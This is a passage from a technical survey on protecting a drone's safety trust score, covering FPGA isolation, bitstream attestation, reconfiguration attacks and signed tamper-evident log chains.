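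One reason to turn readings into true-or-false statements in software is to save space on the FPGA. Engineers measure the size of an FPGA design partly in lookup tables, the small memories that implement logic functions. The design used 45,046 of the chip's 53,200 lookup tables with this step in hardware, and 10,009 with it in software.

Other versions come closer to the first premise. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes an R2U2 variant on an FPGA already on the aircraft. It read sensor values directly from the system bus and could not write to it, so engineers didn't have to modify the flight software. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes another monitor, which engineers generated from a formal specification and built into the superARTIS autonomous aircraft as an FPGA circuit.

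### What the FPGA contributes

An FPGA circuit does not run on the host's operating system. An attacker with kernel privileges can write to any memory the kernel controls, but not to a scoring circuit's internal registers unless a designer has connected them to that memory. In S3A, the PC could write commands and timing messages to the FPGA, but the safety controller's memory was separate.

The circuit's timing is also predictable. A Linux program may have to wait while the processor does something else, but a circuit with its own inputs and memory can take the same number of clock cycles every time. R2U2's Bayesian stage, for example, reduces to a fixed series of additions and multiplications with one division at the end, so engineers can calculate its longest delay in advance.

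The third advantage is a small trusted base, which can make formal proof practical in a way it isn't for a full Linux system. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) proves 33 properties of a circuit that checks instructions on their way to another part of the same chip. The proof took about 15 seconds and covers every possible sequence of inputs. When El-Hadedy planted twelve faults in the circuit, one at a time, the proof correctly failed each time. The proof covers the circuit's source code but not the final layout on the chip, and it treats the encryption component as a black box.

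### Who can reload the circuit

The main objection is that when a chip combines a processor and an FPGA, software on the processor may be able to control the FPGA. AMD's Zynq family is a common example of such chips, and R2U2, WADJET and Nesti and colleagues' pendulum all used one. On these chips, the processor normally loads the bitstream at start-up. El-Hadedy points out that on the Zynq-7000, software on the processor can also reset the FPGA logic, change its clock and load a different configuration later.

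An attacker with these powers can make the score wrong without writing to it. Malware could load a rigged bitstream, or slow the clock so much that an old high score stays in place. If nothing prevents this, moving the calculation to the FPGA adds only one step to the attack.

The processor and the FPGA usually share memory and buses. If the scoring circuit keeps intermediate results in main memory, the host may be able to change them there. Heavy bus traffic can also delay the circuit's data. In S3A, contention on the shared bus caused occasional spikes in the measured times, even without an attacker. Malicious logic elsewhere on the same FPGA can also disturb the power supply and cause faults in neighbouring circuits.

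One answer is to lock the controls using TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that divides the processor into a normal world, where Linux runs, and a secure world, whose memory and devices Linux cannot use. Trusted start-up code can load the bitstream and then reserve the reset, clock and configuration controls for the secure world. According to El-Hadedy, the T-Edge design does much of this on a newer Zynq chip, letting only trusted software write to the protected circuit's registers or reconfigure the logic. But he notes that TrustZone has known weaknesses where it meets FPGA logic, so designers need to check this boundary on their particular chip.

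Designers can also partition the buses. AKER, another system in El-Hadedy's review, puts a small checker around each component that can start a bus transfer. The checker allows or blocks each access, adds one clock cycle, and uses 326 to 730 lookup tables. A simpler option is to give the processor no address for the scoring circuit's registers, which leaves no permission setting for an attacker to change. This works as long as the approved bitstream stays loaded. The circuit can keep its intermediate results in memory inside the FPGA.

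The simplest protection is a separate FPGA that loads its bitstream from its own memory, with no connection that lets the host rewrite either one. An attacker who controls the operating system then has no obvious way to reload the FPGA. Remote updates become harder, since any route for a legitimate update could also be used for an attack. Mohan and colleagues rule out reconfiguration at runtime and suggest that a finished product could use a chip with a permanently fixed circuit. All of these measures preserve whatever was loaded at the start, so a verifier still needs proof that it was the approved bitstream.

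### Approving settings as a whole

A host that can't reload the circuit often still has to configure it. A scoring circuit needs thresholds and may need the memory address of the sensor data. On a Zynq chip, the processor typically supplies such settings by writing registers one at a time. An attacker could then change a threshold without reloading the circuit.

WADJET addresses this kind of problem. El-Hadedy built it for a circuit that multiplies matrices for a language model, and whose jobs each consist of 12 register writes. A separate board, the authority, decides which jobs to approve. It encrypts each job with a sequence number and adds a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The host passes the sealed job to a gate in the FPGA, which stands between the processor and the registers. The gate then:

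1. decrypts the whole job into a holding buffer;
2. checks the tag, and discards the job if anyone has altered it;
3. checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before, and records it;
4. writes the registers, with the start command last.

The gate holds back the whole job because individually approved writes can form a combination that nobody approved. Suppose the authority has approved two profiles for the drone. One allows 20 metres per second but downgrades the drone when the score falls below 0.6. The other allows only 5 metres per second but tolerates scores down to 0.4. If the gate approved each write separately, malware could combine the higher speed with the lower threshold. El-Hadedy tested this kind of mixing on matrix jobs in a software model. With a separate tag on each write, 8,000 of 11,000 attempts started a job that no authority had approved, but none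 did when the gate had to approve the job as a whole.

In tests on a real chip, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time. It used about 7% of the chip's lookup tables. Starting a sealed job took about 13 microseconds, compared with 3 for writing the registers directly, and neither figure includes the authority's work.

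WADJET doesn't solve the reload problem. A reset erases the gate's key, the lock on that key and the record of used sequence numbers, so an attacker who could reset the logic could load a new key and approve any job. El-Hadedy therefore assumes that the secure world guards the reset, clock and configuration controls, but the prototype does not include this protection. WADJET does give the secure world less to do, because it guards three controls and one key and does not have to examine any jobs.

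The host can't alter a sealed job, but it can withhold one, and this limitation could matter more for a safety layer. If the authority sends stricter settings because of bad weather, malware could drop them and leave the old ones in force. El-Hadedy treats this as denial of service and leaves it out of scope. One remedy would be for settings to expire, so the drone falls back to its strictest profile unless it receives a fresh approval. WADJET also doesn't protect the data the circuit reads from memory, so the host could still tamper with sensor readings stored there.

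### Other places to run the score

The main alternatives to an FPGA for separating the score from the host are a separate microcontroller, a hypervisor and a trusted execution environment. A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of the main processor, such as TrustZone's secure world or the enclave in which Habeeb and Chen ran their drone's path planner.

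| Where the score runs | Isolation from the host | Speed | Updates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program on the host | None against an operating-system attacker | Varies with the host's workload | Easy | Almost none |
| Trusted execution environment | Protected memory on a shared processor | Some delay when switching in and out | Fairly easy, through trusted software | Specialist programming |
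| Hypervisor | Separate virtual machine on shared hardware | Messages usually take microseconds | Fairly easy | Processor cores, ports and configuration work |
| Separate microcontroller | Own processor and memory | Enough for a simple score many times a second | Easy, but the host must not control them | One extra part and its wiring |
| FPGA on the host's chip | Own circuit, but shared buses and reload controls | Very fast and predictable | New bitstream through a protected route | Logic space and hardware design |
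| Separate FPGA | Own chip and configuration memory | Very fast and predictable | Most awkward | Extra chip, power and hardware design |

Nesti and colleagues tested the hypervisor option on the pendulum and on a small rover with a lidar. They put the neural network in one virtual machine and the safety controller in another, on the same Zynq chip. More than 99% of test messages made the round trip between the two within 10 microseconds. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a safety stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

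They also simulated an attack by doubling the speed commands from the neural network. The safety side limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision. They concede that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. Nobody tried to break out of the first virtual machine, so the test shows that the speed limits worked but gives little evidence of how strong the isolation is.

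A hypervisor avoids the size, weight and power of a second computer, which matters on a drone, but it still takes considerable work. Nesti and colleagues had to divide the rover's network and USB ports between its two sides, and the safety side needed two processor cores. The safety side also ran its own reduced copy of Ubuntu with ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, which made development easier but put a lot of software back into the trusted base. The pendulum's safety side ran a small real-time operating system on one core, which is much closer to the ideal of a small trusted base.

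A trusted execution environment has similar advantages and also needs no extra chip. El-Hadedy's review includes two systems, CAGE and StrongBox, that use trusted software on the main processor to check each task before an accelerator runs it. The reported slowdowns were roughly 5% to 16%. Calculating a trust score is a different job, so the slowdown could be quite different. But the protected software runs on the same processor as the attacker's code, and any bugs in it weaken the trusted base.

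Speed alone rarely justifies computing the score in an FPGA. A score that changes ten times a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each calculation, and even the pendulum's safety monitor, which ran every 2 milliseconds, was an ordinary program. For a simple score, a microcontroller whose firmware the host can't rewrite probably gives better isolation than an FPGA on the host's own chip, with less design work. Mohan and colleagues used the FPGA to build a prototype quickly, and thought that a deployed system would probably use a trusted microcontroller. An FPGA makes more sense when the safety layer has to process fast data from many sensors at once, or when the platform already has one with a secure way to load it.

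The *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* computes its trust score on the same Raspberry Pi that runs the autonomy software, but it also has a separate microcontroller that could do the calculation. In the published design, the microcontroller only clamps motor commands, enforces time limits and disables the motors if regular signals from the Pi stop. Malware on the Pi could keep sending those signals while reporting a false score. Moving the calculation to the microcontroller would protect the arithmetic, but malware could still change the lidar and camera readings, because both sensors connect through the Pi. The microcontroller does receive the wheel-encoder signals directly, so it could at least compare them with the movement that the Pi reports.

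## Proving which logic is loaded in the FPGA

The second premise requires evidence that the FPGA is loaded with the approved logic. A platform can refuse to load any other logic, record what it loads, or do both.

### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each stage of the start-up checks the signature on the next stage and halts if it is invalid. Measured boot, as in the start-up sequence described earlier, records each stage's hash and continues whatever the hash is.

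Suppose version 3 of the drone's scoring circuit has a bug that makes it treat a missing lidar frame as agreement with the camera, and version 4 fixes it. The maker signed both versions, so secure boot would accept version 3 if an attacker reinstalled it. Measured boot would record version 3's hash, and the delivery company's server, which now approves only version 4, could refuse to let the drone fly. But with measured boot alone, the attacker could load an unsigned circuit that always outputs 0.95. The drone would start normally and could take off before anyone checked the record.

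*Post-Quantum Firmware Integrity Verification for Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (Biondo, 2024) combined both methods on a Zynq development board. Secure boot used RSA signatures, and the bootloader wrote a hash of each component to a log. The board had no physical TPM, so the log needs a firmware TPM or something similar to protect it from later changes. Biondo's list of approved hashes covers the boot ROM and four pieces of software. A platform that computes its score in FPGA logic would also need the bitstream on that list.

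### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Between the drone's FPGA and the delivery company's server, a typical attestation works like this:

1. The chip starts with a secret that no other chip has. The manufacturer burns it into fuses, or the chip derives it from its own physical variations.
2. The chip derives a signing key from the secret, and a certificate links the matching public key to that chip.
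3. When a bitstream arrives, fixed hardware on the chip checks its signature and loads it only if the signature is valid.
4. The same hardware measures the bitstream.
5. The server sends a nonce.
6. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurement.
7. The server checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the hash of the approved bitstream.

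Altera, an FPGA maker that used to be part of Intel, builds a controller called the Secure Device Manager into its chips for this purpose. According to Intel's *Agilex™ 7 Configuration User Guide* (2025), the manager authenticates both its own firmware and the bitstream during configuration. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) says the manager also gives an outside verifier certificates of its identity and signed measurements of the bitstream. According to Frost's *Security*, a technology brief from Altera, a verifier can also check whether the chip has the expected security settings. The manager can reject bitstreams that are no longer valid, so it would stop version 3 if the maker had revoked it and the revocation had reached the drone. The brief is a vendor's account of its own product and includes no test results.

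Intel's *Platform Attestation* describes the procedure for operators. The design software first produces a reference file from the signed bitstream. The operator then loads the design, and the verifier enrols the chip by having it create its identity and firmware certificates. After the operator loads the design again, the verifier collects the certificates, requests the evidence and checks it.

These commands go through a mailbox that software on the chip's processor can also use. Malware on the drone could therefore block a report, but it could not sign a false one without the attestation key. As Frost notes, the manager also signs data for processor software as a general service. So a verifier should accept reports only if they are signed with the attestation key.

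Designs for FPGAs in data centres use much the same sequence. In *ShEF* (2021), the verifier checks that a genuine FPGA produced the report, that the nonce matches and that the hash is as expected. The chip receives the key to decrypt its bitstream only after passing these checks. *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025) also withholds the key until attestation succeeds, and records every result, including failures, on a blockchain. On a drone, withholding the key would stop the scoring circuit from loading until the server had approved it. The drone would then need a connection at every start-up, or a safe fallback for when it has none.

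### Deriving keys with DICE

Altera's chips use an industry standard called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, to establish their identity. The tutorial *Attestation and Identity* shows the derivation in layers. If $s_0$ is the chip's secret, $m_1$ is the hash of the first layer of firmware and $m_2$ is the hash of the next, then:

$$s_1=H(s_0\,\|\,m_1),\qquad s_2=H(s_1\,\|\,m_2)$$

The chip derives its long-term device identity key from $s_1$ and a second key, the alias key, from $s_2$. It signs reports with the alias key and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the alias key.

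Any change to the second layer changes $s_2$ and the alias key, so modified firmware can't sign reports as the approved version. This works only if each layer erases or locks its secret before it starts the next. If malware in the second layer could read $s_1$, it could combine $s_1$ with the approved $m_2$ and calculate the approved version's key.

A certificate can also bind a key to a measurement directly. In *TNIC* (2025), a design for a trusted network card, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the FPGA. The chip's firmware generates a new key pair for the control program, then uses the burned-in key to sign the program's hash together with the new public key. A verifier can then tell which program the new key belongs to.

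### Physical unclonable functions

A secret stored in fuses stays in the chip when the power is off. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead derives the secret from tiny manufacturing differences between transistors designed to be identical.

One common type uses ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Two loops with the same layout run at slightly different speeds. The chip compares them and records a 1 if the first is faster and a 0 if it is slower. It repeats this with many pairs to produce a string of bits that differs from chip to chip. Some pairs are so closely matched that a change in temperature reverses the result, so the chip needs error correction to get the same key every time.

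*Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023) uses the response of a physical unclonable function (PUF) to authenticate the chip, and a ring-oscillator PUF as a source of randomness for its attestation keys. Altera's chips can use a PUF to encrypt other keys so they can be stored in ordinary flash memory outside the chip. A PUF helps show which chip signed a report, but the evidence about the loaded logic still comes from the measurement.

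### BYOTEE and the cost of measuring

*Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA* (Armanuzzaman, Sadeghi and Zhao, 2024) describes BYOTEE, a research system that also attests individual runs of a program. BYOTEE uses FPGA logic to build enclaves, each with its own processor and memory and only the peripherals it needs. The trust-score program could run in one of these enclaves, with the drone's sensors connected directly to the FPGA.

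When the FPGA loads its bitstream, fixed hardware checks the signature and calculates the bitstream's hash, $m$. The host then passes the enclave an encrypted program, its input $x$ and the verifier's nonce $c$. The enclave copies these into its own memory and takes one measurement before running the program and another afterwards:

$$A_{\text{before}}=H(F,m,c,x,P),\qquad A_{\text{after}}=H(F',m,c,x,y,P',A_{\text{before}})$$

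$F$ is the enclave's firmware, $P$ is the program and $y$ is its output. $F'$ and $P'$ leave out the parts that normally change during a run. The second measurement links the output to the program and the input, so it no longer matches if the host changes an output of 0.30 to 0.95.

Armanuzzaman and colleagues consider two threat models. In the simpler one, the enclave's firmware has no bugs and takes the measurements itself. In the more realistic one, the firmware may have bugs that an attacker could exploit by sending malicious input, so a separate module in the FPGA reads the enclave's memory, takes the measurements and signs them with keys that the firmware can't access.

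The step that passes the bitstream's hash to the enclave needs more protection. The hash goes into memory that the enclave shares with the host, so the host could change it before the enclave copies it. The signature check would still reject an unsigned bitstream, but the host might load an old, signed one and substitute the hash of the current version.

Measuring and loading programs was slow on the cheap Zynq-7000 board that the researchers used. A 100 MHz processor built from FPGA logic did the hashing, and each measurement took about 125 milliseconds per 10,000 bytes. For a program of about 2,600 bytes, the two measurements together took 62 milliseconds, which is more than half of the 100 milliseconds between updates for a score that changes ten times a second. For a program of about 12,900 bytes, a single measurement took 154 milliseconds, and loading, decrypting and checking the program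 took another 2.9 seconds.

The true times may be longer. For these two programs, the reported times are almost exactly proportional to program size, even though the measurements are supposed to include about 30,000 bytes of firmware or more. At the same rate, hashing that firmware would add more than 350 milliseconds. A faster processor or a dedicated hashing circuit would shorten the process, and a platform could also measure the program once per flight instead of at every update.

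### What a valid report leaves open

A matching hash doesn't show that the logic is correct. If the approved circuit has the wrong threshold, every drone running it will still pass attestation. Even with a formal proof of the source code, like WADJET's, the attestation report covers only the bitstream, so someone still has to trust the design tools that turned the source code into the bitstream.

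The report may also come from a different device. Suppose an attacker has compromised one drone and has access to an uncompromised drone of the same model. When the server sends a nonce to the compromised drone, its malware forwards the nonce to the uncompromised drone, which returns a valid report. The nonce is fresh and the signature is genuine, so neither check detects the relay.

The company can prevent this simple version by recording which certificate belongs to which aircraft and rejecting all others. An attacker who interferes with enrolment could still register the wrong chip. Even if the record is correct, the report shows only that a particular chip answered, not that it is still connected to the drone's motors. A gate that accepts commands only from a chip holding the right key would give better evidence.

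A report also says nothing about changes after the measurement. This is the gap between time of check and time of use.

### Changing the circuit after the check

Partial reconfiguration replaces one area of an FPGA while the rest keeps working. Designers divide the chip into static partitions, which normally stay the same, and dynamic partitions, which they can replace with a partial bitstream. A drone might use this to switch between image-processing circuits for day and night. Armanuzzaman and Zhao (2022) point out in *BYOTEE*, an earlier version of the same work, that processor software on some Zynq chips can replace part of the logic this way or reload all of it.

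Malware with this power could wait until the drone has sent a valid report, load a scoring circuit that always outputs 0.95, and restore the approved circuit before the next check, so every report would match. Armanuzzaman and colleagues admit that BYOTEE's hardware-based attestation is open to this kind of attack.

The most direct defence is to lock the configuration after start-up with the controls described in the previous section. If the drone needs partial reconfiguration, the chip can at least require a signature on each partial bitstream. Altera's manager authenticates these too, according to Frost. An attacker would then need a signed partial bitstream that does something harmful, such as an old version with a known bug. This defence also depends on a sound signature check, and researchers have broken bitstream protection on some FPGAs.

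Another defence is to read the configuration back from the chip and measure it again during operation. *SACHa*, by Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, proposes a circuit on the FPGA that attests the entire FPGA, including the circuit itself, without a separate tamper-resistant module. The FPGA can then also attest the software on a connected processor.

An attacker who had modified a self-attesting circuit could make it hash a stored copy of the approved configuration instead of the real one. A self-attestation scheme therefore has to leave the attacker no room for such a copy and no way to fetch one in time. It also needs a fresh nonce, because otherwise the modified circuit could return a stored answer.

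In *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices*, Usama, Aman and Sikdar test the circuit's behaviour instead of its configuration. The verifier sends a starting state and a series of inputs. A module in a protected partition applies them to the circuit and reports the resulting states, outputs and timings. To avoid interrupting normal work, the module tests a copy of the circuit and compares the copy's behaviour with the original's.

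In simulations, this method detected all five changes that the researchers made to an oscilloscope circuit, including an extra state and altered control signals. The attestation module used 39 lookup tables, compared with 583 for the circuit, but increased the circuit's power use by about 19%. These figures don't include the copy, which needs about as much logic as the original.

A behavioural test can miss a change that the chosen inputs don't trigger. For example, a rigged scoring circuit might work normally until it receives one rare combination of readings. The method also assumes that the attacker can't alter the protected partition.

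Repeated checks leave the question of how often to run them. Usama and colleagues propose a rate based on the time an attacker needs to inject a change and carry out the attack:

$$F=\frac{1}{T_{\text{inject}}+T_{\text{execution}}}$$

If injection takes two seconds and the attack takes three, the platform should check every five seconds. With an interval of 7.5 seconds, the formula gives the attacker a 50% chance of success. But an attacker who can see the checks would start just after one and have time to finish before the next. The operator also has to guess how long the injection and the attack will take. A rigged circuit might need only milliseconds to let a harmful command through, in which case the checks would have to run many times a second.

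### Measuring a device that has deadlines

Frequent measurement can conflict with the device's main tasks. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) studies this conflict on a microcontroller with a real-time operating system, the kind of computer that might control a drone's motors.

Traditional attestation hashes the whole program memory without a break. If other code could run in the middle, malware could escape detection by moving from memory the device hasn't hashed yet to memory it has already hashed. The device therefore switches off interrupts, which also stops all its normal tasks. A full measurement on one test board took about half a second. In that time, a control task that runs 100 times a second would miss nearly 50 runs in a row.

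An earlier method called SMARM divides the memory into blocks and measures them in a secret random order, allowing other tasks to run after each block. Malware may know how many blocks the device has measured, but not which ones. Its best strategy is to move to a random block after each measurement. With $n$ blocks, it escapes a complete pass with probability:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n\approx\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

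A 37% chance of escape is far too high for a safety layer. Seven passes reduce it to less than one in a thousand, but on this board they would take about 3.4 seconds.

The block size determines how long each interruption lasts. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon ran the measurement alongside a task that repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second. The task kept close to its normal rate with blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, but slowed to about 30% of that rate with 4,096-byte blocks. That slowdown could easily crash a drone if the task controlled its motors.

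Surprisingly, the slowest task was affected as much as the fastest, although each block stopped it for only about four milliseconds. The operating system probably keeps time by counting timer interrupts about a millisecond apart, and misses some when interrupts are off for longer than that. This would also explain the limit of 1,024 bytes, since a block of that size takes just under a millisecond.

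Smaller blocks take up more protected memory because the device has to store the secret order in which it measures them. The order takes 576 bytes with 1,024-byte blocks and about 13,000 bytes with 64-byte blocks. SMARM+ offers two slower methods that use less memory. The first stores only one bit per block, to mark which blocks it has measured. The second calculates each position with encryption and stores no list. With 64-byte blocks, the total time rises from 0.64 seconds to 9.3 seconds with the first method and 4.2 seconds with the second. With 1,024-byte blocks, it rises only from 0.49 seconds to 0.53 and 0.73 seconds.

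A microcontroller has to stop its other tasks during measurement because the same processor does both. An FPGA may avoid much of this interruption, since one circuit can read back the configuration while the scoring circuit keeps running. Malware could still try to move rigged logic around during the readback, but the chip can block reconfiguration until the readback finishes without pausing the scoring. The hash must exclude memory that changes during normal operation, such as the running score, or an uncompromised circuit would give a different measurement each time.

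## Signing and chaining the scores so that changes show

Even when the FPGA holds the approved circuit, its scores pass through the host's memory, disk and radio. The third premise is that a key the host cannot use binds each score to the circuit, to its place in the sequence and to its time.

### What a record contains

Each time the delivery drone's circuit calculates a score, it could produce a record with five fields:

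| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the previous record | 32 bytes | Links the records in order |
| Counter | 8 bytes | Exposes gaps and repeats |
| Time | 8 bytes | Exposes an old score that someone presents as current |
| Score | 2 bytes | |
| Digest of the inputs | 32 bytes | Fixes which sensor readings the circuit used |

The circuit hashes the whole record and signs the result. For record number $i$, with time $t_i$, score $s_i$ and input digest $d_i$:

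$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,i\,\|\,t_i\,\|\,s_i\,\|\,d_i),\qquad \sigma_i=\mathrm{Sign}_k(h_i)$$

The key $k$ should be specific to the approved circuit. If the chip derives its keys from a measurement of the bitstream, as in DICE, a different circuit gets a different key, so the signature also shows which logic produced the score.

Everyone who checks the chain has to hash exactly the same bytes. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026), a draft format for sensor networks, therefore fixes the order and encoding of every field. Under such a rule, the drone would store 0.85 as the whole number 55,705 (out of 65,536) rather than as text, which one program might write as "0.85" and another as "0.850".

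The input digest is a hash of the sensor readings. Lidar and camera data are too large to send by radio, so the host stores them. After the flight, an investigator can hash the stored readings, compare the result with the digest and recompute the score. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar division for cloud computers. The component that evaluates the evidence stays inside the protected area and sends out only signed results, partly because the raw evidence can run to gigabytes.

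### Rewriting a score

Suppose the lidar and camera start to contradict each other, and the drone's next three scores are 0.85, 0.46 and 0.44. With hashes shortened to four made-up characters, the chain looks like this:

| Record | Previous hash | Score | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 0.85 | a31f |
| 2 | a31f | 0.46 | 7c09 |
| 3 | 7c09 | 0.44 | e52b |

Malware on the host now changes the second score to 0.85. The hash of record 2 becomes, say, 19d6, but record 3 still contains the old hash, 7c09, so the check fails.

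The malware could repair this link by writing 19d6 into record 3 and recalculating that record's hash too. Hash functions need no key, so a chain without signatures only catches an attacker who doesn't recalculate the hashes. But the signature on record 3 covers e52b, and the malware can't sign the new hash. Since e52b depends on everything before it, a valid signature on the last record covers the whole chain, as long as the key is safe.

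A TPM can keep the chain instead. The FPGA sends it the hash of each record, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, and the TPM extends a register with each one:

$$R_3=H(H(H(0\,\|\,m_1)\,\|\,m_2)\,\|\,m_3)$$

The host stores the records. A verifier repeats the calculation and compares the result with a signed report of the register. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) point out in *Not Discrete Enough* that these registers return to zero only when the TPM resets. The TPM standard also provides a few registers that software can reset, and the designer must avoid those.

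### Deleting the last record

Suppose the malware deletes record 3 and leaves record 2 unchanged. The first two records still link correctly and the signature on 7c09 is genuine, so the chain verifies. If the malware also deletes record 2, the last score in the log is a healthy 0.85.

In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik call deleting the most recent log entries a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because an attacker who has just broken in wants to remove those entries, which may show the break-in. They found that several earlier logging schemes were vulnerable to it.

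*PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026), a draft format for audit logs, separates three checks for a verifier. The verifier can tell from the records alone whether they are consistent with each other. It needs an external reference point to tell whether any are missing, and an external witness to tell whether they existed at a certain time. The truncated log passes the consistency check, so the drone needs some other evidence of how many records there should be.

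One way to detect a record deleted from the end of the log is to check the counter inside the hardware. After the drone lands, the verifier sends a nonce and the FPGA returns a signed statement that its counter stands at 3. The log ends at 2, so a record is missing. A TPM register gives the same protection because its value still reflects the deleted record. Both methods require the hardware to survive the flight and the host to pass on the hardware's reply.

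If the counter starts again from 1 after a restart, malware that can reset the FPGA could discard the whole first chain and present only the second. The hardware therefore needs a count of restarts that survives a loss of power, which TPMs already keep. According to *A Ridiculiously Short Intro into Device Attestation*, a standard TPM command returns a signed report of the chip's clock, the time since power-on and a reset counter. If the reset counter has advanced by eight but the company has logs for only seven start-ups, one log is missing.

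Regular timing also reveals deletions. A score that changes ten times a second should leave 12,000 records after a 20-minute flight, so a log with only 11,400 is missing a minute of records. Ma and Tsudik acknowledge that a fixed rate would expose truncation but object that most logs record irregular events and that writing at a fixed rate wastes resources. This objection hardly applies to a trust score, which the circuit calculates at a fixed rate anyway.

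If the drone also transmits its records, each one acts as a heartbeat, and the operator notices within a second or so when they stop. A building between the drone and the operator can also block the signal. The gap is much more suspicious if the drone regains contact and still can't supply the missing records.

A receiver has to tolerate such gaps without accepting replays. By default, El Khatabi's format rejects a record whose counter is more than 64 behind the highest accepted value. The reference implementation also rejects a record more than 64 ahead, and requires explicit resynchronisation after a break in continuity. These limits suit slow environmental sensors, but if the drone sent ten scores a second, it would exceed the forward limit after a radio outage of about 6.4 seconds, or 0.64 seconds at 100 scores a second. It would need a wider window or a quick way to resynchronise, for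 example with a new nonce.

The strongest protection against deletion is a copy that the attacker can't reach. Once the company has received record 3 with its signature, nobody can pass off a log ending at record 2 as complete. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998), a founding paper on tamper-evident logs, suggests that machines also exchange their latest chain values and record them in each other's logs. If two drones at the same depot did this, an attacker would have to tamper with both.

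Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the machine that writes and signs the log may be dishonest. It could roll the log back, continue it differently and show each version to a different auditor. Each version would be internally valid, so tamper evidence depends on inspection, as it does for Weingart, and the auditors have to compare the signed values they have received.

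Comparing long chains takes a lot of data, so they replaced the chain with a tree of hashes. Proving that a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data with a simple chain, but 3 kilobytes with their tree. A drone recording 100 scores a second would take about nine days of flying to produce 80 million records, so the difference matters more for a company with a fleet than for a single flight.

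### Where the time comes from

A signed timestamp is only as reliable as the clock that supplies it. Malware can change the host's clock, and a spoofed satellite signal can supply the wrong time. The FPGA can count the ticks of its own oscillator, but it needs outside evidence to connect that count to real time.

Trusted timestamps can show the earliest and latest time a record could have been made. *TUDA* (2022), a draft method for attestation without nonces, uses tokens from a trusted time service. If a record contains a token from 14:00:00, the drone must have made the record after that. If the company receives the record's hash at 14:00:02 and has a time service stamp it, the drone must have made the record before the time on the stamp. The host can widen this interval by delaying messages, but the time the record was actually made will still fall within it.

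### Logs from a compromised machine

Schneier and Kelsey's own scheme uses a secret that changes after every record. The machine uses the secret $A_j$ to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with the secret can produce, and then replaces the secret with its hash:

$$Z_j=\mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(h_j),\qquad A_{j+1}=H(A_j)$$

The machine erases the old secret each time it replaces it. An attacker who breaks in after record 500 finds only $A_{501}$ and can't work backwards to the earlier secrets needed to forge earlier tags. But if the attacker arrives after the machine has written record 500 and before it has replaced the secret, that record is exposed. A trusted server that knows $A_0$ can calculate every secret and check every tag.

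The verifier must check every tag in this scheme. As Ma and Tsudik show, an attacker with the current secret can alter old records, recalculate the chain and put a valid tag on the newest record. A verifier that checked only that tag would accept the altered log, even though the old tags no longer match.

Ma and Tsudik detect truncation by merging all the tags into one running tag and discarding the individual ones, so removing any record makes the merged tag invalid. But they assume the attacker arrives late. Malware on the drone from the start could save the merged tag after record 2 and present it later, so the tag would have to stay inside the hardware until a verifier asked for it.

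Schneier and Kelsey state that nothing can protect the entries a machine writes after an attacker has taken control of it, and this limit applies to all these schemes. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, reproduces an email in which Kelsey likewise says that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

Separate hardware is meant to keep new log records reliable even after malware takes over Linux on the drone, because the FPGA that writes the log still works correctly. This holds only if malware on the host cannot get its own records signed.

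### Signing on request

The easiest design breaks this condition because the FPGA passes its score to a Linux driver, which sends it to the TPM for signing. If the FPGA calculates 0.30, malware in the driver can send 0.95 instead. The false score gets a genuine signature, the correct counter and the correct time, and it passes every check on the chain because nobody has changed the record since the TPM signed it. The same thing happens if the driver extends a register, since the TPM can't verify where the value came from.

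This behaviour is normal for security chips. ProvenRun's *The HSM Is Step One* notes that traditional hardware security modules (HSMs), which are larger devices similar to TPMs, will sign anything for a caller with the right credentials. ProvenRun is a vendor promoting an alternative, but the description is accurate.

Several common protections do not help:

- **A password on the key.** The driver needs the password, so malware can read it from the driver's memory.
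- **A key that works only after an approved start-up.** Malware that arrives later leaves the start-up measurements unchanged, and the TPM continues to sign.
- **A restricted key that signs only the TPM's own reports.** The host can't invent a report, but it can extend a register with a false value and request a genuine report of it.

The *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes a design that stores keys in a secure chip but calculates the trust score on a Raspberry Pi. If the Pi sends its scores to the chip for signing, malware on the Pi can send false scores to be signed too.

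The key must therefore be usable only by the scoring logic in the FPGA. Designers can keep the key in the FPGA, or keep it in a TPM and build an authenticated channel between the two.

### A key in the FPGA or in a TPM

When the signing key is in the FPGA, internal wiring carries each finished record from the scoring circuit to a signing circuit. The signing circuit has no other input, so the host cannot submit messages for signing. This design is fast and needs no extra chip, but the signing circuit takes up logic space and adds to what people have to review. Many FPGAs also lack protected memory that keeps a counter when the power is off.

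The key must also be inaccessible to any general signing service on the chip, such as the one in Altera's manager, or the original problem returns.

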